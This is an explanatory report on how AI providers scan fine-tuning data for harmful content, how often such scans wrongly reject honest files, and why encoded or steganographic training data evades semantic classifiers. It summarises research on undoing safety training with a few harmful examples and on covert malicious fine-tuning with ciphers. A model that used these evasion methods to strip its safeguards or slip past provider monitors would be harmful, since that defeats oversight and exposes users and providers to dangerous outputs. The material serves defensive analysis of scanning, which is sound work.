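# Scanning fine-tuning data for malicious content, and why encoded data can pass the scan

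## What is a fine-tuning job, and what is a data scan meant to prevent?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Before release, its developer normally gives it safety training, which teaches it to refuse requests for things like malware or instructions for violence. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, usually to give it a house style, a fixed output format or skill at one narrow task. Several AI companies sell this as a service. The customer uploads a file of examples, the company trains a version of its model on them, and the customer then uses that version over the internet. Each such order is a *fine-tuning job*, and the company that runs it and serves the resulting model is the *provider*. Before training starts, the provider usually runs a *data scan*, an automatic check of the file for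 content that breaks its usage policies.

The file is a list in which each line, or *row*, holds one training example, usually a prompt with the response the model should learn. In Microsoft's guide for customers of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, the sample file teaches a chatbot named Clippy to be sarcastic. One row contains a standing instruction that describes Clippy as factual and sarcastic, a user's question about the biggest ocean, and the desired response: "The Pacific Ocean. It's not like it's a small pond or anything." The other nine rows follow the same pattern. The purpose of the training is to make the model sarcastic even about questions that aren't in the file, which should happen with enough rows like these.

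Training works by making the uploaded responses more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the procedure as a search for the change Δθ that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

θ is the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and Δθ is the adjustment that training makes to them. For row i, s is the standing instruction, u is the user's message, a is the response, and p is the probability that the adjusted model gives to that response. The sum gets smaller as the model gives the customer's responses higher probability. Nothing in the sum rewards the model for keeping its old refusals, so whether they survive depends on how the new weights affect the rest of its behaviour.

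OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* explains that when the job finishes, the customer receives an identifier for the new model and sends requests to it in the same way as to the original. The provider keeps the weights and runs the model on its own servers, so it bears much of the responsibility for any harmful answers.

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. Its remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027, but existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft (2026), by contrast, announced new grading models and wider regional availability for one of its fine-tuning methods in April.

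### Three ways a job can go wrong

The obvious worry is that a customer wants a model that answers harmful requests the original refuses, and uploads rows that teach it to. In their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) suggest that a customer might also corrupt a model to incriminate the provider, by prompting it for something terrible and then pointing to the server that delivered the answer. They present this as a possibility that safety legislation could create.

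An honest customer can also upload bad rows without knowing it. Training data often comes from elsewhere (a purchased dataset, scraped web pages, logs of what users typed), and somebody may have tampered with it along the way. Huang and colleagues describe a milder version, in which customers collect harmful data by accident and upload it because they do not, or cannot, inspect it. They consider accidental uploads more common than deliberate ones. The same rows have the same effect on the model whoever put them there, but rejecting the file gives an honest customer a useful warning, while it obstructs a malicious one.

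In the remaining case, the data contains no harmful rows. Qi and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that fine-tunes a model into a study assistant for high-school students. The company trusts the original model's safety training and takes no precautions of its own. Fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals as a side effect, and the assistant starts producing material unsuitable for a school. Their experiments showed that fine-tuning on popular, harmless datasets does weaken refusals, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data.

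A data scan can help with the malicious customer and with the honest customer whose data somebody has tampered with, because either file may contain something to find. It offers little protection to the study assistant. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief by the same team, recommends telling customers that the original safeguards may not survive fine-tuning. This is a modest remedy, but it reaches customers whose data would pass any scan.

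### The ten-example finding

Providers' concern about small amounts of data largely began with experiments that Qi and colleagues published in October 2023. They found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a widely used OpenAI model, on about ten harmful examples could undo most of its safety training for less than $0.20. Llama-2-Chat, an openly downloadable model from Meta, was similarly fragile.

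The researchers tested the fine-tuned models on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4, a stronger model, scored each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), and human raters checked its scoring. The fine-tuned models complied with requests on subjects that the training rows did not cover. Henderson and colleagues conclude that this kind of fine-tuning removes a restraint on bad behaviour that the model had already acquired, rather than adding new bad behaviour.

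That reading would explain an apparent contradiction. Microsoft's guide tells customers that ten rows, the minimum for a job, are too few to influence responses noticeably, and OpenAI reports improvements with 50 to 100 examples. Both companies are advising on how to teach a model something, and removing a refusal seems to take much less data. Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with no more than a hundred examples, and they point out that developers use thousands or even millions to instil it.

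Both of the 2023 models are now old, and the figure of ten may not hold for newer ones, but the underlying problem remains. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, confirmed that eight kinds of malicious fine-tuning still worked on a set of OpenAI models that included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that training on a single example had weakened the safeguards of 15 openly downloadable models. Its researchers used a different kind of training from the one described above, so their one example is not directly comparable with the earlier ten. They advise anyone who adapts a model to run safety evaluations alongside the usual capability tests.

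Other researchers have tested files in which only a small share of the rows are harmful, which is closer to what a provider would have to catch. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned openly downloadable models on files of 1,000 rows and measured how often the resulting models gave unsafe answers to malicious requests they had not seen before. With ordinary fine-tuning, the rate was 15.1% for a clean file, 21.0% with 50 harmful rows, 27.6% with 100, and slightly lower, at 25.8%, with 150. These increases are far smaller than the near-total collapse of 2023, but still large for a file in which nine rows out of ten are harmless.

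The customer is unlikely to notice any of this. In experiments that Huang and colleagues summarise, a model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of short texts performed about as well with harmful rows in the file as without them. An honest customer who tests only that task would see good results and deploy the model.

### Where a provider can act

A provider controls the whole process, so it can intervene before training, during training, after training and while the model is in use.

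The data scan happens before training. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a typical arrangement, in which a job fails if the file contains harmful content above a set level of severity. Rejecting a file at this stage saves the provider the cost of training, prevents a dangerous model from being created, and means the customer can learn which kind of content caused the problem. However, the scan examines text, while the provider cares about how the model will behave after training. Harmful-looking text is a proxy for harmful effect, and much of the rest of the subject concerns cases where one occurs without the other.

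Besides scanning the data, a developer can also try to harden the original model so that later training weakens its refusals less. Researchers usually class this as an "alignment stage" defence, meaning one applied during the model's safety training, long before any customer is involved.

During training, the provider can change the training procedure. It can mix in examples of proper refusals, penalise the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, or try to identify suspicious rows as training proceeds and keep the model from learning them. Liu and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the training objective, and they report fewer unsafe answers than with six rival methods and comparable performance on the customer's task. Maintaining that performance is what makes this stage difficult. Huang and colleagues require any defence to keep the model safe after training on bad data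 while still letting it learn what an honest customer is paying for. Without the second requirement, a provider could meet the first by not training the model at all.

After training, OpenAI tests each model in 13 categories of harm and blocks deployment if too many responses in any category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and withholds it if the rate of harmful answers exceeds an acceptable level. Providers generally do not repeat the safety training at this point. Huang and colleagues give two reasons: repeating it for every job would take too much computing time, and it might erase the customisation that the customer wanted.

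Once the model is in use, the provider can still filter requests and answers. Henderson and colleagues list this as a possible mitigation, along with scanning the training data. Filtering acts on real conversations, including requests that no tester thought of. But it has to work every time for as long as the model is available, whereas a training file has to be rejected only once.

In early 2024 Henderson and colleagues judged that no existing measure was foolproof. They added that the provider of a closed model could at least attempt checks that nobody can impose on a downloadable model, though with some loss of privacy, since the provider would have to read every customer's data.

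### How to tell whether a scan is any good

Two numbers describe how well any such check performs. The *detection rate* is the share of malicious items it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items it flags. Both are needed because a scan that flagged every item would have a perfect detection rate but also a 100% false positive rate.

Suppose a provider receives 1,010 jobs, of which 10 are malicious and 1,000 are harmless. Its scan flags 8 of the malicious jobs and 20 of the harmless ones, so the detection rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 2%. Of the 28 flagged jobs, 20, or about seven in ten, belong to customers who did nothing wrong. Malicious jobs are presumably rare among all the jobs a provider receives, and the rarer they are, the larger the share of flagged jobs that are harmless. The false positive rate also depends on whether it counts rows or jobs.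 A check that wrongly flags one row in a hundred will flag something in most harmless files of several hundred rows, so the rate for rows can be much lower than the rate for jobs.

Most checks produce a score, and the provider acts when the score passes a threshold it has chosen. A lower threshold catches more malicious jobs but also stops more harmless ones. Egler and colleagues measured this trade-off for their auditing agent, a language model that can read the training file and question the model from before and after training. With no false alarms allowed, the agent flags 6.2% of audits of malicious models. It flags 56.2% at a false positive rate of 1%, and 60.1% at 5%. The test included only 100 audits of harmless models, 20 for each of five models, so the difference between the first two false positive rates is a single audit. The figures are therefore better evidence that the trade-off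 exists than of the exact rates a provider would see.

The percentages do not measure the harm a false positive does. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on a Microsoft support forum, Ayala (2025) described a job that failed because Microsoft's checks had found violent content in the data. Her organisation was building a classifier and needed those rows. Following the error message would in effect have meant deleting them, which would have removed part of what the classifier was supposed to learn.

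## How do providers scan uploaded data, and what do they reject?

To scan uploaded data, a provider reads the file, scores each row for harmful content, uses the scores to decide whether the job goes ahead, and tells the customer the result. Microsoft and OpenAI have each described parts of this procedure, but neither has published the exact numbers it uses to decide.

### Reading the file

Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes an automatic first check that the file is in the required format and smaller than 512 MB. Customers can also upload a validation file, a second set of rows that the provider uses to measure the model's progress but not to train it. Microsoft scans this file too. The message that Ayala received about violent content referred to the validation file, and an OpenAI customer reported the same thing in *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*.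 A harmful validation row does no damage by itself, because validation rows don't change the model's weights, but customers usually draw both files from the same data, so a problem in one suggests a problem in the other.

The service then checks the content automatically while importing the data. Microsoft runs this check in a private workspace for each customer and stores no training data to do so.

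### Scoring the rows

The provider scores the rows with a classifier, a model trained to sort items into categories. A moderation classifier takes a passage and returns a score for each kind of harm it is trained to detect. It is a *semantic filter*, which means it scores text by its apparent meaning.

Microsoft's data check covers violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. Microsoft's filters on deployed models grade the same four kinds of content as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and the data check probably uses the same scale. The medium grade for violence covers both instructions for hurting somebody and neutral historical references to genocide and known mass shootings, so a row from a history course can receive the same grade as a row the scan is meant to catch. The grade depends heavily on how the classifier interprets context, because violent terms in historical or educational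 contexts can also count as safe. Microsoft trained and tested the classifier in eight languages and warns that its accuracy may vary in others.

When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, it said that it passed training data through its Moderation API, a free classifier available to any developer, and through a moderation system powered by GPT-4. OpenAI may have changed this process since then.

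OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the public classifier's 13 categories, which subdivide harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Six apply to images as well as text. For each input, the developer receives an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each category.

OpenAI measures the classifier's accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is another name for the detection rate. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision, and the area summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, while random guessing scores about the share of harmful items in the test data.

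The classifier scores highest on sexual content (0.950) and lowest on threatening harassment (0.637) and self-harm instructions (0.673). The category for advice on committing illicit acts scores 0.747, and its violent subcategory 0.725. These two scores matter most for the malicious customer, who typically wants a model that gives such advice. The scores can't be converted into a false positive rate for fine-tuning files, because precision depends on how common harmful items are in the test data. OpenAI tested only on datasets available in September 2024, when it released the classifier.

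OpenAI warns that the classifier may be biased against some demographic groups because it learned from text that is often hostile towards them. A harmless row might then score too high because it mentions one of those groups. To reduce this bias, OpenAI generated sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", filling the gap with either a group of people or an object such as a blanket. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data of an earlier version raised its average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

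### From scores to a decision

Under Microsoft's severity rule as worded, a fine-tuning job fails if even one row exceeds the set severity level. Microsoft does not publish that level.

OpenAI's current guide to supervised fine-tuning describes tests of the finished model, but no scan of the text before training. However, customers whose files are rejected receive an error message saying that the file either contains "too many examples" that violate the usage policies or attempts to create outputs that do. "Too many" implies that OpenAI tolerates some flagged rows. The second reason may refer to what the file as a whole would teach the model, but the message doesn't make this clear.

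OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning* sets a different rule for images. The company excludes any image that contains people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to tell humans from bots) and trains on the rest, so a customer doesn't lose the whole job over a few unsuitable images. This rule would be risky for harmful text, because removing the flagged rows leaves the ones that the classifier missed. If a file contains 100 harmful rows and the classifier catches 80, the provider trains the model on the other 20, which is more than the ten or so that Qi and colleagues needed for their attack.

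Amazon's rules are less specific. Its cloud business, AWS, offers fine-tuning of models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Claude 3 Haiku, one of Anthropic's older models, as an option. *Troubleshooting model customization issues* includes an error for jobs that automated tests flag as possibly inconsistent with Anthropic's terms. An older version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* warned that customers might be charged for a job that failed because of the model's responses, so at least some of the tests seem to have examined the trained model rather than the file. A newer version omits that warning and makes customers responsible for the data they upload, but gives no categories or threshold for training files.

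On Vertex AI, Google runs automated safety classifiers to detect abuse, and may log a customer's prompts if the classifiers flag something suspicious. *Safety and content filters* describes how Google blocks unsafe prompts and answers, including with some filters that customers cannot adjust. These checks apply when somebody uses a model. They don't show whether Google scans tuning files for policy violations, or what rule it would apply.

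### How many flags should a provider tolerate?

Suppose a customer uploads 10,000 harmless rows, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless rows. On average it will flag ten. If the provider rejects a file on any flag, this one passes only if the classifier makes no mistake in 10,000 attempts. Assuming that the mistakes are independent, the probability is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

so the provider refuses 99.995% of such honest jobs.

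Now suppose the provider rejects only files with more than 20 flags. False flags exceed 20 in about 0.16% of cases, so nearly all harmless files of this size pass. But harmful files can pass too. If somebody adds ten harmful rows and the classifier catches 80% of them, the expected number of flags rises from 10 to 18, and the file still passes about 77% of the time. Even if the classifier caught all ten, the file would pass 58% of the time, because the count alone doesn't distinguish correct flags from false ones.

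The harm those ten rows would do is uncertain. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, every example in the file was harmful. Liu and colleagues saw unsafe answers increase when one row in twenty was harmful, but here only one in a thousand is.

A fixed tolerance is unsuitable for short files. A provider that tolerates up to 20 flags would accept the smallest permitted job, which has ten rows, even if every row were openly harmful. It could instead tolerate a fixed share of flagged rows, such as 0.2%, which is also 20 rows in a file of 10,000. The table shows the proportion of files a provider would refuse under each rule, with the same assumed error rates.

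| File | Reject on any flag | Reject above 20 flags | Reject above 0.2% of rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 harmless rows | 99.995% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 10,000 harmless and 10 harmful rows | nearly 100% | 23% | 23% |
| 1,000 harmless rows | 63% | nearly 0% | 8% |
| 10 harmless rows | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 10 harmful rows | nearly 100% | 0% | nearly 100% |

The percentage rule handles the ten-row file, but it rejects 8% of harmless 1,000-row files. It allows only two flags in a file that size, and the classifier sometimes flags three or more harmless rows by chance.

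A provider can do better by having a slower, more accurate system review the flagged rows. If that system dismissed 90% of the false flags and none of the correct ones, the file of 10,000 harmless rows would average one false flag instead of ten. The provider could then lower its tolerance to five flags, which would pass 99.9% of harmless files and refuse about 98.5% of files with ten harmful rows added. OpenAI used a free classifier and GPT-4 together, possibly in this way, but did not explain how it combined them.

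These figures all assume that false flags occur independently, but they are likely to cluster by subject. A file of cooking questions might produce none, while a file of crime reports might produce hundreds, so a tolerance for occasional mistakes wouldn't help the customer with the crime reports.

### What the customer learns

Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails the data check. The message that Ayala posted named the category, violence, gave a count of 70, and had a space for sample line numbers. An earlier customer seems to have received less help. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, Cohen (2024) complained that Microsoft's service had not identified the offending rows.

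OpenAI's rejection messages for text data became less informative. In *Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on hateful content*, one customer quoted an older message that gave the category, hate, and recommended using the Moderation API to find the offending rows. Customers of later models have posted a version that gives no category.

Providers have a reason to withhold details, because an explanation that helps an honest customer correct a file can also help a malicious customer. In wguo6358's thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, a participant who appears to work for OpenAI wrote that the company initially kept its messages about images vague to prevent abuse. They added that the moderation systems sometimes block images incorrectly and that more specific reasons were coming.

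### Honest files that fail

Most of the public evidence about wrongly refused jobs comes from individual forum posts, and outsiders generally cannot inspect the data behind them. Customers whose jobs succeed have little reason to post, and someone with harmful data could make the same complaint as someone with harmless data. The posts therefore don't show how often scans are wrong, but they do describe some recurring problems.

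The most common complaint is that OpenAI rejected a file after its public Moderation API had passed it. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer ran every row through the API, which flagged almost nothing. A second customer, in *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, removed every flagged row before uploading the rest. A third reported in *Fine-tuning blocked* that every row scored below 0.001. OpenAI rejected that file for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models but accepted it for GPT-3.5.

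If the reports are accurate, OpenAI's scan uses something besides the public classifier, and may use it differently for different models. One possible explanation is the GPT-4 system that OpenAI described in 2023. Another is that OpenAI scans for more kinds of content. Its tests of finished models include categories that the public classifier does not list, such as propaganda and certain sorts of advice. OpenAI has not confirmed either explanation. Cohen's case is easier to explain, because he cleaned a file of film and television dialogue with OpenAI's tool and then submitted it to Microsoft, which has its own classifier and thresholds.

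Customers can struggle to correct a rejected file. In the thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic researcher was blocked from training GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse, using examples that included some crude language. OpenAI's support staff recommended reviewing the data and checking it with the Moderation API. The researcher objected that deleting rows would make the new model impossible to compare with earlier ones, then tried a public benchmark of political tweets and received the same error. Another participant removed the 17 rows flagged among 900, but OpenAI still refused the file.

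Some customers cannot remove the offending text without abandoning the project. The person who wanted to fine-tune GPT-3.5 on hateful content was building a model to write counterspeech, replies that challenge hate speech. Every row paired a hateful prompt with such a reply, so every row contained text that the scan was designed to flag. Ayala's classifier needed violent examples for a similar reason. In both cases the model was meant to respond to or classify the objectionable text, and the response it was supposed to learn could be harmless. Since training rewards the model for reproducing the responses, a scan that judged each response in light of its prompt should make fewer of these mistakes. It would still have to examine the prompts, because a short response like "Yes, do it" can be harmless or harmful depending on the question.

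Another remedy is to review the customer's purpose. AWS acknowledges that safety mechanisms cannot distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate need, such as that of law enforcement analysts who review threats. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) announced that customers with an approved purpose could adjust the moderation of two of Amazon's own models, except for the controls that protect children and privacy. These settings apply to models that process or generate sensitive content, and AWS did not say that approval would exempt a training file from a scan. At Microsoft it apparently does not, since Ayala's organisation already had permission to modify the filters on deployed models and its fine-tuning job still failed. The apparent OpenAI employee mentioned a similar review of partners who wanted to train on images of people.

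Refusing an honest customer can also lead them to do the work elsewhere, with no provider scanning the data or filtering the results. Another forum member advised the counterspeech developer to fine-tune an uncensored, openly downloadable model instead.

Customers' estimates of how many images were wrongly rejected can be unreliable. One participant in wguo6358's thread estimated that OpenAI had wrongly excluded about 100 of 22,000 images, or 0.5%. The estimate from wguo6358, whose pictures showed industrial settings, was almost 80%, but some of those pictures turned out to include human faces by accident. In *Issue with Too Many Image Skipping During Vision-Fine-Tuning*, a customer whose dataset was mostly plant photographs had 1,730 of 9,443 examples skipped, but the listed reasons included broken links and invalid formats as well as people.

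### What the scan does well

Running a classifier over a file once takes far less computation than training a large model on it, and OpenAI offers its moderation classifier free of charge. *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* includes a customer's log in which validating the files took seven seconds and training took about 47 minutes. The log doesn't show which checks ran in those seven seconds, so it is only a rough indication of how long a scan takes.

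The scan is also effective against a file that is openly harmful throughout, even if the classifier is mediocre. A classifier that detects only 50% of harmful rows would still flag about 50 in a file of 100 harmful rows, far more than any sensible tolerance. An uploaded collection of dangerous questions and answers is therefore likely to fail at this stage. But that detection rate applies only to text whose harmful meaning the classifier can read.

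## Why can a filter that reads meaning miss encoded text?

A semantic filter can recognise harm only in forms of writing that its training prepared it to read. Encoded data is text rewritten by a rule, so that only a reader who knows the rule can recover its meaning. If the filter can't apply the rule, it can't detect the harmful content, even though that content is still in the file.

### From text to a score

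*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early version of its moderation classifier. Annotators labelled text samples using detailed definitions of each kind of harm, and the classifier learned to predict their labels. Many samples came from real traffic to OpenAI's products, because models trained only on public datasets performed badly on it.

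When a classifier of this type receives a passage, a program called a tokenizer first splits it into *tokens*, which are fragments from a fixed list: common words, usually whole, and pieces of rarer ones. The main part of the network turns the tokens into a set of numbers, h, that summarises the passage. A final layer then computes a score for each category of harm. In simplified form, the score for category k is

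sₖ = σ(wₖ · h + bₖ)

The weights wₖ measure how strongly each feature in h is associated with that kind of harm, bₖ is a starting value that is the same for every passage, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The filter flags the passage if sₖ exceeds the threshold for that category.

A classifier learns whatever features predict the labels, and these can differ from what a person would call the meaning. Markov and colleagues mention that a classifier of film reviews may judge "a short and moving film" differently from the same phrase with "movie" in place of "film". Their own classifier could wrongly learn to flag anything of the form "X is hateful". Both mistakes involved ordinary English, which the classifiers had seen a great deal of.

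Encoded text contains few of the features with large weights, so its score should stay close to the starting value. That value is likely to be low because harm is rare. In a sample of prompts to OpenAI's models, Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% and hateful threats in 0.017%. Although they enriched the training data with harmful examples, a low score is still the sensible default when a classifier detects no sign of harm. The provider therefore can't tell from a low score whether a passage is harmless or the classifier couldn't read it.

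The way OpenAI collected the classifier's training data may have made this worse. Annotators received random samples, samples that the classifier at the time scored highly, and samples it was unsure about. Encoded harmful text that the classifier confidently scored low would have reached annotators only in the random samples, and they would have had to decode it to label it correctly. OpenAI still uses a similar process for its current classifier. It has published results on tweets, forum posts and Reddit comments, but none on encoded text.

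### One harmless sentence in three forms

ROT13 is a well-known encoding that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, returning to A after Z. Base64 is a standard way to write computer data using 64 common characters. It turns every three characters of ordinary English text into four.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain English | Water the plants on Friday. |
| ROT13 | Jngre gur cynagf ba Sevqnl. |
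| Base64 | V2F0ZXIgdGhlIHBsYW50cyBvbiBGcmlkYXku |

An English reader understands the first line immediately. The second looks like a sentence in an unknown language, because its spaces, capitals and full stop are in the usual places. The third doesn't look like language, although a programmer would probably recognise the format.

A tokenizer would probably keep "Water" and "plants" whole but break "cynagf" into short fragments, because its list of tokens comes mostly from ordinary text. Joining the fragments restores the original string, so no information is lost, but the classifier has learned little or nothing about what those fragments mean in that order. In Base64, the same word also produces different characters depending on where it falls in the groups of three bytes, so the classifier can't simply learn one new spelling for each word.

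The classifier would probably give all three lines a low score. That is correct for a sentence about watering plants, but only the first line's score would be based on what the sentence means. If the sentence were a threat, the plain version should score high, but the other two might score no higher than before.

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two openly downloadable moderation models from 2024, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. Out of 100 harmful prompts in plain English, the models blocked about 98 and 99 respectively. They blocked none of the prompts in Base64, and in ROT13 Llama Guard blocked two and WildGuard none, although each encoded prompt came with a line naming the encoding. A lenient threshold can't explain these misses, because the models also blocked 23 and 45 of 100 harmless plain-English prompts on similar topics. When the researchers reversed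 the order of the words but left each word intact, the models still blocked 65 and 73 of the harmful prompts, so recognisable words were apparently enough for most verdicts.

### The scanner and the trained model

A scan judges a training file by how the scanner interprets the text, but the harm the file can do depends on how the model trained on it interprets that text. For ordinary files, the two interpretations are usually close enough for the scan to be useful. The scan can miss harmful text when the model can decode it and the scanner can't, either because the model already knew the encoding or because it learned the encoding in training.

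Fine-tuning rewards the model for reproducing an encoded response just as it does for any other response, so the model can learn to read an encoding that the scanner cannot.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a way to state this precisely. In classical information theory, encrypting a message does not reduce the information it carries, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Xu and colleagues instead measure information relative to V, the set of prediction methods available to a particular reader:

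I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here X is the text and Y is what the reader wants to predict, such as whether the text is harmful. H_V(Y) is the smallest average error any method in V can achieve without the text, and H_V(Y | X) is the smallest average error any method in V can achieve with the text. The error on each item is −log of the probability the method gave the correct answer.

Suppose that half the rows in a collection are harmful. A reader who must guess without seeing them has an average error of one bit. If the best method in V reduces this to 0.2 bits by reading the rows in plain English, the rows contain 0.8 bits of usable information. If somebody then encodes the rows and no method in V can use the encoded text, the error returns to one bit and the usable information falls to zero, even though a reader who knows the encoding rule can still get 0.8 bits from them. *Understanding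 Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) describes such information as still existing but unusable by the same family of models. A real scan can do worse than the formula suggests, because the formula uses the best method in V, while the provider has one classifier that it trained on other text.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) compares two such readers, one that knows the encoding and one with similar abilities that doesn't. It defines the steganographic gap as the first reader's usable information minus the second's, which is 0.8 bits in the example above. The researchers designed this measure to find hidden reasoning in the text that AI models write while working on a problem, but a fine-tuned model and a scanner that lacks its training differ in much the same way.

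*Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that fine-tuning on encoded data could make GPT-4 comply with encoded harmful requests without triggering OpenAI's safeguards at the time. OpenAI's scan flagged 99% of the harmful data when the researchers submitted it in plain text, but it did not stop the encoded version. An unmodified GPT-4 classified only 4.2% of the fine-tuned model's encoded outputs as harmful, although nearly all of them were.

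The 99% figure shows that the scan could recognise this kind of harm, so poor recognition does not explain why it missed the encoded text. The 4.2% figure suggests that a more powerful scanner is not enough by itself. The judge was the same model as the one it was judging, but without the fine-tuning, so it lacked the encoding rule.

These results are from 2024, and later models read encodings better. In *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (2026), a model called GPT-6 Sol recovered the full text of instructions written in a simple cipher 94.2% of the time, apparently with some decoding help. A current model judging the same outputs might flag many more than 4.2% of them. This helps a provider only if it scans with such a model. The small classifiers that make scanning cheap may still fail on encodings that larger models can read.

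*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under certain cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. The model can do that much computation and the filter can't, so only the model can read instructions hidden in a puzzle.

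In another of their proofs, the user and the model share a secret key, and even filters with far more computing time fail. Fine-tuning is somewhat similar, since it can leave the customer and the model with a rule that the scanner lacks. But the filter in the proof has no access to the key, whereas a provider has the whole file from which the model learned the rule. The proofs also concern prompts rather than training data, and Ball and colleagues accept that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways. Their work is a reason not to assume that a fast and reliable filter exists for every model, but it doesn't estimate how often real scans fail.

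### Standard encodings, unfamiliar encodings and hidden messages

Some encodings hide more from a semantic filter than others. Standard encodings such as ROT13, Base64 and Morse code hide little more than the familiar words. Their rules are public, and ordinary software can reverse them exactly. A semantic filter that misses harmful text in Base64 might well catch it if another program decoded it first.

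When an encoding is unfamiliar, the filter also lacks the decoding rule, and somebody has to work it out. There are only 25 ways to shift the alphabet as ROT13 does, but about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to rearrange it. Codebreakers use statistics instead of trying them all. If the original text is in English, for example, the most frequent symbol probably stands for E. This method needs a fair amount of text, so it may be possible to work out the rule from a whole file but not from a single short row.

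Language models are much worse at decoding arbitrary letter substitutions than standard encodings. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) classes ROT13 decoding tasks as easy and arbitrary substitutions as hard, because the model has never seen them. *Rashid* (2026) reports that language models are far from able to undo an unknown substitution when the original language is also unknown. When the original was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, the tested model consistently predicted English.

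Steganography hides a message in ordinary-looking text, so there isn't even a sign that there is something to decode. In the classic illustration, which Anwar and colleagues trace to a 1984 paper by Gustavus Simmons, prisoners plan an escape in messages that a warden inspects. The warden may correctly conclude that a letter is about the weather and still miss the plan hidden in it. Similarly, a semantic filter may score the visible text accurately and miss the hidden message, so making it better at recognising harm in visible text wouldn't help. In the strongest form of steganography, no statistical test can distinguish the text from an ordinary message.

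In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's moderation classifier on harmful prompts in seven encodings. Some encodings scrambled the text, and others hid it in ordinary-looking lines. The classifier caught none of the prompts in six of the encodings and 0.2% in the seventh. On unencoded text, which included both harmful and harmless prompts, its accuracy was 66% to 79% in six test sets and 99.8% in another. The tests used prompts to fine-tuned models rather than rows of training data, but a data scan that relied on this classifier would have the same problem.

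An encoding is a threat only if the model can learn to use it. Youstra and colleagues tried two ciphers that were more secure, but dropped both because the fine-tuned model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, could not produce harmful answers in them. They also found that larger models lose less of their reasoning ability when working in a cipher, and they expect future models to learn more sophisticated ciphers. Progress in AI may therefore give providers better scanners while also increasing the number of encodings that fine-tuned models can use.

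### Did the filter fail to read the text, or misjudge it?

A filter can also recover the harmful meaning of an altered text and still pass it. Further training on verdicts could correct that error, but it would not help if the filter never recovered the meaning. In that case, the provider needs a filter that can decode the text or a separate decoding step.

Zhang and colleagues tried to distinguish the two failures by examining the moderation models' *hidden states*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They trained a simple detector on the hidden states for plain English prompts, then applied it to the hidden states for encoded prompts. If the detector classified a prompt as harmful but the model labelled it "safe", they counted this as reading without blocking.

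In one simple cipher, Llama Guard initially seemed to recognise the harm in 77% of the harmful prompts, though it blocked none of them. But its underlying general-purpose model couldn't decode that cipher at all, so the detector had probably picked up some superficial feature of the text. For many other encodings, controlling for length removed the apparent signal. The harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and the harmful prompts remained longer on average after encoding.

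After these corrections, only one light alteration of the text still gave clear evidence that the filters read harmful prompts without blocking them. This happened with about 8 of 100 harmful prompts for Llama Guard and 7 for WildGuard, and both models blocked most of the others. For true ciphers, including ROT13, Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know whether the filters failed to read the text or read it and failed to block it. Failure to read is more likely where the underlying model can't decode the cipher, but their detector could have missed a meaning that the model represented in a more complicated way.

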